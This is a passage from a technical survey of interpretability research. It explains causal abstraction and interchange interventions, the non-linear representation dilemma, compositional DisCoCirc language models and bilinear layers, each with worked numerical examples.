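- In practice, compression often produces interpretable results. This is the strongest of the replies, because it rests on experiments with transcoders, weight-sparse transformers and other methods. It supports the conjecture for the cases that researchers have examined, without showing how often compression produces parts that resist interpretation.

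A refinement could also create so many small boxes that nobody could follow the diagram. Gauderis and colleagues answer with a theorem about compositionally sparse functions, which are built from a polynomial number of smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. The class includes every efficiently computable function. But that includes randomly initialised transformers too, so we can't learn from the theorem what training has produced. A polynomial number of boxes can also be far more than a person can read, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the decomposition. Gauderis and colleagues leave the automated search to future work and suggest tensor networks as one method.

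### Definitions based on symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that earlier proposals, including that of Tull and colleagues, give no formal way to verify interpretability and no principles for designing interpretable models. They suggest defining interpretability relative to a user, so that a model is interpretable for a particular user if it satisfies four conditions, which they call symmetries.

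1. Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and applying the user's mental model must give the same result as running the real model and translating its output.
2. Information invariance: the model can reduce its input to a much smaller representation that keeps everything relevant to the output.
3. Concept-closure invariance: translations between the model's concepts and the user's preserve meaning. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects.
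4. Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

Each of the last three conditions addresses a weakness of the first. Checking every prediction is impossible even for small inputs, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. The second condition makes the check more manageable by requiring a smaller representation. The third excludes translations that would make the first condition trivial, for example by giving every output the same name. The fourth is meant to ensure that the user understands how the model behaves, beyond getting its answers right.

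Their example of the fourth condition is a model of "exclusive or", which gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot simulate it, because no weighted sum is high for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher who can also reason about functions with a kink can simulate it with x₁ + x₂ − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 in the first two cases and 0 in the others. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

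These conditions exclude much of current interpretability research. Barbiero and colleagues disqualify sparse autoencoders because the mapping from their features to the output has no structure that a user could reason about. Even a decision tree fails the conditions if it works on individual pixels instead of concepts. The models that come closest to meeting them have built-in structure. Concept bottleneck models, for example, must pass their information through human concepts before reaching an answer.

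Gauderis and colleagues object that such strict conditions are hard to apply to trained black boxes, which need not satisfy them. They prefer to grade explanations by how short or faithful they are. For someone studying an existing language model, this is more useful than learning only that the model fails the conditions.

They also say that their principles recover counterparts of the four symmetries, but the match is loose in places. For instance, structural invariance is supposed to follow from separating syntax and semantics. But one can draw the exclusive-or model as a diagram and assign a function to each box, and the student still can't simulate it.

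Barbiero and colleagues consider the objection that interpretability has no universal definition because it depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their conditions explicitly mention a user, so one definition can give different answers for different people. This answers the objection in principle, but it assumes that the user's class of mental models is already known, much as the other two frameworks leave their vocabulary unspecified. Their article is a position paper and reports no experiment. A later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), again derives requirements from the limits of the user: concept alignment, formal interaction and bounded reasoning.

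An experiment using the factors of the rank-2 matrix could provide evidence about both approaches. Researchers could give one group of people the parts "rain" and "sprinkler", give another group two arbitrary mixtures of those parts, and ask both groups to predict the model's outputs. The two descriptions have the same number of entries and compute the same function, so a difference in people's accuracy or speed would reflect how hard the parts are to interpret. Repeating this with many decompositions would show whether ranking them by a proposed code gives the same order as ranking them by people's performance.

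## Causal abstraction as a natural transformation

When several decompositions of a network are equally short, interventions can provide evidence that counting bits can't about which one follows the network's own steps. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the theory of causal abstraction to develop an intervention-based test for neural networks. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that the condition behind this test is the commuting square of a natural transformation.

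### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. Network one has two hidden units, which hold 2(a + b) and c, and it outputs half the first plus the second. Network two has hidden units that hold a and b + c, and it outputs their sum. Both networks return a + b + c for every input, so we can't tell them apart by comparing inputs and outputs.

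An interchange intervention can do this with a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). In the proposed algorithm, we run the base input but replace S with its value from the source, which is 9, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. We then try the same in each network, swapping one hidden unit at a time.

| Network | Hidden units, base | Hidden units, source | Output after swapping the first unit | Output after swapping the second unit |
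|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (6, 3) | (18, 7) | 12 | 10 |
| Two | (1, 5) | (4, 12) | 9 | 13 |

The first unit of network one behaves like S, and neither unit of network two does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. It is 100% for the first unit of network one.

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. Suppose another network keeps a, b and c in three separate units and adds them all at once. Swapping the first two units together gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the proposed algorithm requires. Swapping the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as an algorithm that computes b + c first would require. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues that shows the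 same ambiguity in neural networks more generally.

### Values spread over several units

Geiger and colleagues at first swapped neurons directly, but a network may spread a value over many neurons. Consider a network with hidden units a + b + c and a + b − c, which outputs the first unit. The base input gives (6, 0), so a + b and c are both 3. The source input gives (16, 2), so a + b is 9. Replacing only a + b with its source value should make the output 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping one unit gives 16 or 6. Half the sum of the two units is a + b, and half their difference is c. If we convert to these coordinates, replace the base value of a + b with 9 and convert back, the units become (12, 6) and the output is 12.

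Distributed alignment search, a later method from the same group, looks for such coordinates automatically.

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. An alignment map, which must be invertible, converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. The original method uses rotations.
3. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the right answer after a swap.
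4. The network runs with the corresponding coordinates swapped and converted back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the alignment map until the network gives the right answers, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

### The consistency square

Lorenz and Tull start from queries, the questions people use a model to answer. One query about the addition algorithm is "What is the output if S takes a value to be supplied later?" The algorithm is the high-level model, and it assigns to this query the function that maps the supplied value s and the three inputs to s + c. In network one, the matching low-level query sets the first hidden unit to some number x, and its function returns x/2 + c.

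A map τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. Here it halves the first hidden unit and leaves inputs and outputs unchanged. Write Q_L for the low-level function and Q_H for the high-level one. Lorenz and Tull require that

τ∘Q_L = Q_H∘τ

With x = 18 and the base input, applying Q_L first gives 12, which τ leaves unchanged. Applying τ first turns 18 into 9, and Q_H then gives 9 + 3 = 12. The two routes agree for every x and every input.

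This is the square in the definition of a natural transformation. Both functors start from the category of high-level queries. One maps each query to the function of its low-level counterpart, the other maps it to the high-level function, and τ relates the two.

The map τ must be deterministic and reach every high-level value, but it may send several low-level values to the same high-level value. Lorenz and Tull illustrate this with a standard example in which 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign has run up to two advertisements. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each. The petition passes if it gets more than 49 yes votes. If the groups cast 10, 20 and 25 yes votes, it passes with 55. If an intervention reduces the first group's count to 3, it fails with 48, regardless of which three people in that group voted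 yes.

### Mapping queries down or up

A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one, with the values left open. In the addition example, it maps "set S" to "set the first hidden unit". An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones and suits queries with specific values. For example, it maps "set the first hidden unit to 18" to "set S to 9".

Upward abstractions are useful because many low-level interventions can correspond to the same high-level one. For example, there are 5,456 ways to choose three yes voters from a group of 33, and all of them map to "set the group's count to 3". Lorenz and Tull prove that filling in the values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one, provided τ reaches every high-level value. Most of the literature uses the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull consider the downward form more fundamental because it depends only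 on structure.

They recover several existing definitions from the same square by changing the set of queries.

| Kind of abstraction | Queries that must agree |
|---|---|
| Constructive | Setting any group of variables to any values |
| Interchange | Setting variables to values that they take on some input |
| Counterfactual | Asking several "what if" questions about the same case |
| Distributed | Intervening after an invertible change of coordinates |

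An interchange abstraction guarantees less than a constructive one. If all inputs are whole numbers, the first unit of network one is always even, so interchange interventions never set it to 7. Someone who edits activations by hand could set it to 7, and would need the stronger guarantee.

### Matching the parts as well as the answers

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger kind of abstraction, called component-level abstraction. It maps every box of the high-level diagram to a diagram of low-level boxes, and the square must commute for each box separately. In network one, the box for S corresponds to the part that computes 2(a + b), and the output box corresponds to the part that halves this number and adds c.

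They prove when a constructive abstraction extends to this level. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the condition concerns only how units are connected. If a set of low-level units represents a high-level variable X, any path to those units from the units of another high-level variable must pass through, or start at, the units that represent X's direct causes.

Whether this condition holds depends on how one draws the network. An ordinary fully connected layer has a wire from every input to every hidden unit. In network one, the wire from c to the first unit has weight zero, so it doesn't affect any answer, but it is still a path from c to the unit for S. The condition fails until someone deletes that wire. In a trained network, the weight would more likely be small than exactly zero.

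Models with random steps need a stricter condition. If one low-level step feeds two high-level variables, each high-level box needs its own copy of that step. This is harmless for a deterministic function but not for a random step such as a coin toss, because the two copies can give different results. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest extends to the component level.

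Englberger and Dhami (2025) had already defined causal abstractions as natural transformations in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, working directly with the two models' mechanisms without a separate notion of a query. Lorenz and Tull say that this definition needs a correction, after which it coincides with component-level abstraction for causal models. The corrected definition therefore excludes cases in which all the answers to queries agree but the components do not, such as network one with its zero-weight wire.

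Englberger and Dhami's definition treats the diagrams that use each box at most once as a category, but these diagrams are not closed under composition, which a category requires. For example, "toss a coin" and "keep the result and toss again" each use the coin box once, but their composite uses it twice.

Englberger and Dhami add a variant in which the natural transformation runs from the high level to the low level. It merges values that respond to their causes in the same way, whereas the usual definition merges values that have the same effects. In a voting example, the variant can group voters even if some favoured the proposal more from the start, as long as the group's total captures everything the advertisements changed. They also cover concepts that don't correspond to separate neurons, such as three concepts stored as three directions in a plane. All three can't be set independently,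 so Englberger and Dhami relax the rule that a functor must preserve ⊗ exactly.

### Errors in a chain of abstractions

Exact abstractions compose. If a mid-level model abstracts a network and a high-level model abstracts the mid-level one, the high-level model also abstracts the network. But for a trained network, the square usually commutes only approximately. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) used enriched categories to study how bounds on the approximation error behave under composition.

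The basic estimate follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the two routes round the lower square differ by at most ε₁, and the two routes round the upper square by at most ε₂. If the upper translation map magnifies distances by at most a factor K, the routes round the combined square differ by at most

Kε₁ + ε₂

With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.2 and K = 10, the bound is 1.2. If we instead measure error by the largest difference in the probability of any event, no translation map can increase it, so the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors.

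An interchange intervention accuracy of 99% is an average, not a bound of this kind, since the remaining 1% of answers may be wrong by any amount.

### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

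1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions mild. They show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second with probability 1. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, although in practice such models seem able to produce every output.

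An implausible algorithm for computing a + b + c illustrates why the theorem holds. It multiplies a by b, divides the product by b, then adds b and c. If the product is taken from the source input (4, 5, 7), it is 20, so the right answer for the base input (1, 2, 3) becomes 20/2 + 2 + 3 = 15.

Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three units and adds them. An alignment map can store the product in one coordinate and use the others to identify the input. The swap then combines the product 20 with the identity of (1, 2, 3). No input produces this combination, since the product for (1, 2, 3) is 2. The map can therefore convert it into any activations, including some for which the network outputs 15. If suitable activations are chosen for every such combination, the map becomes a lookup table for the algorithm's answers.

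When a swap changes nothing, the map and its inverse cancel, so the network gives its own answer. The fifth assumption is needed because that answer must already be correct.

Network two does not satisfy the second assumption. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give the hidden units the values (1, 5), but S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no alignment map can recover S from these units.

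### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves neurons as they are; rotations and reflections, which are linear; and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear.

In their first task, the input is two pairs of vectors, and the correct output is true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. They trained a three-layer feedforward network to do this with over 99% accuracy, then tried to align it with several algorithms. With linear maps, alignment accuracy for algorithms that first compute whether one or both pairs are equal dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended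 on the map. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on a randomly initialised network.

Accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from the copy and the other inputs. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, since further experiments suggested that the information was present.

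They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For example, after a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the text "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names would follow the order ABAB or ABBA.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size aligned perfectly with the algorithm. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before it, even though they had not learned the task.

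Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but a perfect score is meaningless if the maps are unrestricted.

### Possible ways out

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, but a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This favours linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalise this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. Other researchers have found features that don't lie along a single line, such as the days of the week, which form a circle.

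Linear maps can also mislead in simpler ways. The network with hidden units a + b + c and a + b − c passed the test for S after a change of coordinates that amounts to a 45-degree rotation. But its first unit adds all three numbers, and its output doesn't depend on the second unit. The swap worked only because converting back to the original coordinates moved information from the second unit into the first. Makelov and colleagues call such effects interpretability illusions. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argue that these cases may be artefacts of the evaluation and depend on what counts as a cause.

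Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. A map that had memorised the answers for particular names would fail in this way. The test would catch much of the overfitting behind the theorem, but researchers still have to decide which inputs a genuine explanation should cover.

Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They have debated the same trade-off for probes, where a powerful classifier may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network, but never agreed on an answer. One option is to measure the map's complexity in bits, as Gauderis and colleagues do for decompositions, but this requires choosing an encoding.

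The categorical form expresses the dilemma but does not solve it. Lorenz and Tull describe distributed abstraction as an invertible change of coordinates followed by an ordinary abstraction. The change must keep inputs separate from the other variables and must not create causal loops, but it can be arbitrarily complicated. One could require it to be a rotation, and the rest of the theory would still apply. But the theory gives no reason to prefer rotations, so that reason has to come from evidence about how networks store information.

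Requiring the parts to match doesn't remove the freedom either. In the network that keeps a, b and c in three units, infinitely many settings of the units give each output. An unrestricted map can match these one-to-one with the combinations of S, c and a third number in which S + c equals that output. In the new coordinates, the output depends only on S and c, as in the algorithm. The same construction works for the algorithm that multiplies first.

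### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An analyst could then study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

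Their method creates variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions. If two networks share an algorithm, the first should be no closer to its own variants than to the second, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the results split evenly and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants. If the networks are closer to their own variants in 104 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.96, and if they are closer in 199, it is 0.01.

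Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Networks from the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 for networks from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

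The indirect object identification experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit and GPT-2 models another. However, the method could alter only components selected using those published circuits. For a new task, someone would have to find the circuits first, though they wouldn't have to interpret them.

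A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which Sun and Toneva expected because these tokens depend heavily on syntax. Congruity for articles and prepositions did not differ from the average. Sun and Toneva chose the token groups by intuition, and the 0.48 average is hard to interpret without knowing the congruity of two unrelated tasks.

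The method relies on linear similarity, which separates addition networks one and two. No linear map turns network one's units, 2(a + b) and c, into network two's, a and b + c, because network one's units don't determine a. But a linear map does turn network one's units into a + b + c and a + b − c, so the measure doesn't separate network one from a network with those units, even though that network ignores the second unit and adds everything in one step. Comparing many variants is meant to help in such cases, since any change to an ignored unit leaves the output the same.

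## Networks built from interpretable parts

Interpretability researchers usually look for a network's parts after training, but they can also choose the parts beforehand. Tull and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that decisions about bail, loans or hiring call for models whose structure people can follow from the start, and that such models often perform as well as black boxes. Standard examples of such models are linear formulas and lists of rules. More ambitious attempts include language models whose wiring follows grammar and neural networks whose layers split exactly into simpler pieces.

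### Grammar as wiring

In 2010, Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed DisCoCat ("distributional compositional categorical"), a model of sentence meaning. Nouns are vectors, verbs are arrays that act on them, and grammar determines which noun goes where. In the simplest version, the verb "likes" is a matrix L, and the meaning of "Alice likes Bob" is the number aLbᵀ, where a and b are the vectors for Alice and Bob. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), this number is the top right entry of L, while "Bob likes Alice" gives the bottom left entry, so the two sentences can differ in meaning although they contain the same words.

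DisCoCat has no way to join one sentence to the next. Coecke's later framework, DisCoCirc, turns a whole text into a string diagram. Every person or thing is a wire that runs through the diagram, and verbs are boxes that change the wires they touch. *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023) presents a parser that produces these diagrams from English sentences.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) gives the example "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." Its diagram has three wires, for Alice, the park and the milk. The box for "moved to" joins the wires of Alice and the park, and then the box for "grabbed" joins those of Alice and the milk. The "moved to" box is itself made of a "to" box with a hole that "moved" fills, so "ran to" would reuse the same "to" box. To answer "Is Alice in the park?", the model ignores the milk wire,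 compares the story with the statements that she is there and that she isn't, and picks the statement that overlaps more with the story.

Suppose every wire carries two numbers, with (1, 0) for the park, (0, 1) for the kitchen and (0, 0) for an unknown location. With suitable functions, "moved to" copies the park's vector onto Alice's wire, and "grabbed" copies Alice's vector onto the milk's. After both sentences, all three wires hold (1, 0), and the answer is yes because Alice's vector matches the park's. The grammar doesn't guarantee this result, since a "grabbed" that reset Alice's vector to (0, 0) would fit the same diagram. The model has to learn the right functions in training.

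The grammar does guarantee some independence. If we add "Bob moved to the kitchen", the new box touches neither Alice's wire nor the park's, so it can't affect the answer, whatever the weights are. The box for "Bob moved to the park" would touch the park's wire, so it may affect the answer.

### Training on short stories, testing on long ones

In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained DisCoCirc models to predict whether two people in a story are walking in the same direction. In the easier of two datasets, people walk north or south, turn around, follow someone or go in the opposite direction from someone. The harder dataset adds east and west, and left and right turns.

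The boxes in these models are quantum circuits. Each person's wire carries one qubit, whose state corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere. The researchers trained the circuits in simulation on ordinary computers, using stories with at most eight people. They then tested the circuits on stories with up to 20 people and compared them with a transformer, an LSTM and GPT-4. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and most of the figures are approximate.

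| Model | Two directions, training stories | Two directions, larger stories | Four directions, training stories | Four directions, larger stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoCirc | 100% | 100% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Transformer | 66% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| LSTM | 68% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-4, not trained on the task | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The researchers also ran the two-direction model on a 20-qubit quantum computer, using 129 stories about 21 to 30 people, and saw no significant drop in accuracy. They could use only stories whose circuits fitted on the machine.

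The result for larger stories slightly overstates how well the model generalises, because the researchers had used those stories to choose the final model. In a separate check, they trained models on five different splits of the two-direction data. All five answered every small story correctly, but one did worse on larger stories. Compositional wiring therefore allows this kind of generalisation but does not guarantee it.

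The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The transformer got only two thirds of its training stories right, so its failure on larger stories doesn't show that it had learned a rule but couldn't extend it. It had about 390 training stories in the first dataset and 874 in the second, which is very little for a transformer. It also had to learn 30 names, around 60% of its vocabulary, whereas DisCoCirc represents everyone as "person" and distinguishes people by their wires.

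The researchers had also written part of the solution into DisCoCirc. They defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as following someone and then turning around, and made a right turn the exact reverse of a left turn. Duneau and colleagues acknowledge that no fair direct comparison is possible. As a better test, they suggest giving the transformer many copies of each story with different names and averaging its answers. They tested GPT-4 in April 2024, with stories in batches of 50, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

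### What the trained words mean

Because the models have few parts, the researchers could examine each one. In the two-direction model, north and south lie near opposite poles of the sphere, and "turns around" rotates the sphere by roughly half a turn. Thirty turns in a row should cancel out but have about the same effect as one, so each must be off by about six degrees. The box for "follows" pushes the states back towards the nearest pole, which removes the accumulated error if a story has no more than 15 turns in a row. The words therefore approximately keep their intended meanings, and the analysis also predicts which stories will cause mistakes.

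The four-direction model is over 80% accurate, but its representations of the words do not preserve their meanings. North ended up close to west, and south close to east, and "follows" distinguishes only these two groups. A single qubit can't reliably store which of four directions someone faces, so an ideal model would need two qubits per person. The model still does well because few stories end with the two people facing at right angles to each other.

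The researchers checked this explanation by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding a left or right turn lowered the accuracy, as expected, since it put many more pairs of people at right angles. Adding "follows" raised it to 100%. From the test score alone, one would have concluded that this model had learned the four directions. The labelled parts made it practical to find out that it hadn't, although the labels were misleading.

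### Four tests of compositionality

Duneau later compared quantum and neural versions of DisCoCirc on an extension of a standard reading task, in which people move between rooms and pick up or drop objects. The neural versions place wires side by side, while the quantum versions combine them with the tensor product, so each added qubit doubles the size of the description.

Her score combines the accuracy a on familiar texts with the accuracy b on new ones:

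score = a × (1 − 2 max(0, a − b))

A model with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 gets a score of 0.57. A model with 0.70 on both gets 0.70, even though it answers fewer questions correctly in each set. The score therefore rewards consistency and needs to be read together with the accuracies.

| Test | What changes | Quantum version | Neural versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Longer texts | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
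| Substitutivity | Synonyms | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | New combinations of known words | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |
| Overgeneralisation | Some training answers are wrong | kept to the rule with up to 30% wrong | no clear trend |

On the first two tests, accuracy was roughly 0.9 to 0.97 on training texts and 0.7 to 0.8 on new ones. On the third, the non-linear neural version did no better than guessing. Both kinds of model have the same grammatical wiring, so it can't account for the difference between them. Duneau leaves comparisons with other kinds of model to future work.

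She also examined the components of the quantum model trained for the productivity test. It had learned to group most synonyms together, but when asked "Is Andrew in the park?" it answered something closer to "Is somebody in the park?", so it often wrongly said yes when another person had been there. Longer stories contain more such visits, which explains why accuracy fell with length.

The model was also poor at distinguishing a person's current location from earlier ones. Duneau finds this unsurprising because the circuits are reversible. In the example with Alice, "moved to" has to overwrite her old location with the park's vector, but a reversible operation on those two wires can't erase the old value. The earlier "follows" box avoided this problem by using an extra qubit that the model then discarded.

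### Surgery and rewriting

If the parts of a model do mean what their labels suggest, one can explain its answers by editing the diagram. Tull and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which one can apply to the story "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Bob follows Alice." A good model's answer is that Alice and Bob are going in the same direction.

Diagram surgery replaces part of a diagram with something else, generalising the interventions used in causal models. Changing Bob's "walks south" to "walks north" leaves the answer unchanged, while removing "follows" changes it to no. The answer therefore depends on Bob following Alice, not on his earlier direction. In a transformer, an analyst would first have to find where the network stores Bob's direction, which was the difficult step in causal abstraction.

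A rewrite explanation uses equations between diagrams. Unlike the rewrites that relate different attention mechanisms, these must preserve the function. Suppose the story continues with "Alice turns around. Bob turns around." If the model represents the words correctly, having one person follow another before both turn around gives the same result as having the leader turn around before the other follows. We can therefore move "Bob follows Alice" to the end, where it determines the answer. This argument covers stories of any length that can be rewritten in this way, so we don't need to run the model on each one.

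The argument depends on the equations, which training may satisfy only approximately. Suppose Alice turns around thirty times in a story. The rule that two turns cancel lets us remove all the turns in fifteen steps and conclude that she faces her original direction. In the trained two-direction model, each step introduces an error of about 12 degrees, so after fifteen steps she faces the other way. In the four-direction model, the corresponding equation for a left turn fails badly even when applied once. Equations that the designers built in, such as a right turn cancelling a left turn, hold exactly.

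### How much language fits

The experiments use small vocabularies and simple stories, partly because of software limits. *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025) reports that earlier tools generally could not handle large real-world texts, and presents a system meant to do so. After generating a circuit for a novel, researchers would still have to train the parts that represent its words before the circuit could do anything useful.

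Computing time is another obstacle. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024) proves that question answering with quantum DisCoCirc is BQP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. Ordinary computers are therefore unlikely to handle large cases in general. The neural versions avoid this problem, but they did worse on new combinations of words.

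Some features of English are also hard for this approach to handle. "Is green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometre range" pick out the same things, so a model that builds meanings strictly from parts may give them the same meaning. It then can't distinguish "Mary believes that grass is green" from "Mary believes that grass reflects light in the 550 nanometre range", although Mary may know nothing about wavelengths. Duneau points out that one can introduce a separate version of "green" for Mary's beliefs, but this enlarges the vocabulary and weakens the claim that words have stable meanings. She restricts her models to a part of English without such cases. She expects this restriction to matter less for legal documents or logic puzzles than for poetry or reported speech.

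### Layers that multiply

Designers can also build structure into a network without naming its parts in advance. The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues had to stop at each neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, but multiplication is easier to decompose. If two paths bring 3 and −2 to a neuron that squares the sum of its inputs, its output of 1 is the sum of 9 from the first path, 4 from the second and −12 from the two together.

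Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this property. Their feedforward layers multiply the input x, here written as a column, by two weight matrices and then multiply the results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix turns the result into the layer's output. For example, a layer could have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units, where W is the identity matrix and V has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The output is the sum of the two units.

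| Input | First unit, x₁(x₁ − x₂) | Second unit, x₂(x₂ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | −2 | 4 |

For zeros and ones, this is the "exclusive or" that no weighted sum can compute. To find out how the layer does it, collect the coefficients of all products of two inputs in a matrix Q, which here has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The output is xᵀQx. One can always make Q symmetric without changing the output, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches or shrinks. The output is then

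λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each λ is the stretching factor for the unit-length eigenvector v. In the example, (1, −1)/√2 has the factor 2 and (1, 1)/√2 has the factor 0, so the output is (x₁ − x₂)². The layer responds only to the difference between its inputs, which neither hidden unit shows by itself. We learned this from the weights, without running the layer on any data.

The rank-2 matrix discussed earlier had infinitely many equally short factorisations. Using eigenvectors leaves only one, apart from the signs of the vectors, if all the factors λ are different. But the eigenvectors may not be the directions a person would choose. For example, a layer that computes x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² contains two simple patterns, x₁ and x₁ + x₂, which aren't perpendicular. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they give 0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂ and 0.53x₁ − 0.85x₂ instead.

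### Digits, language and depth

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvectors for each digit had much effect, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by 0.01%. Many of them looked like parts of digits. The strongest two for the digit 5 detected the horizontal stroke at the top. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors responded mostly to stray pixels near the edges of the image, a sign of overfitting visible in the weights.

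They also tried a public challenge in which a network labels digits by a hidden rule. The label is "true" if an image resembles either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. In their bilinear version of the network, one eigenvector contained almost the whole rule. Others had already solved the challenge for the original network, using its training data and a hint. The bilinear method needed neither, but it doesn't work on the original network, so it explains only a replacement trained on the same task.

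In a language model, the researchers found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not". To find it, they needed features that sparse dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, had learned from the model's activations. The weights showed how input features combine into output features, but not what any feature means.

Bilinear layers appear to lose little performance. In one set of tests, they did as well as the standard alternative when given the same training time and marginally worse when given the same amount of data. Earlier work by Noam Shazeer found them better than layers that replace negative numbers with zero and slightly worse than SwiGLU, a popular design in current models.

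Exact decomposition becomes harder with depth. One bilinear layer multiplies two inputs together, two layers multiply four, and three multiply eight. With 512 inputs, a full table of coefficients for one output has about 69 billion entries after two layers and 5 × 10²¹ after three. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) introduces χ-nets, which avoid this table by keeping the computation as a tree of small tensors. Copying the input is the only non-linear step. An algorithm ranks the hidden dimensions in every layer by importance, so researchers can remove the least important ones.

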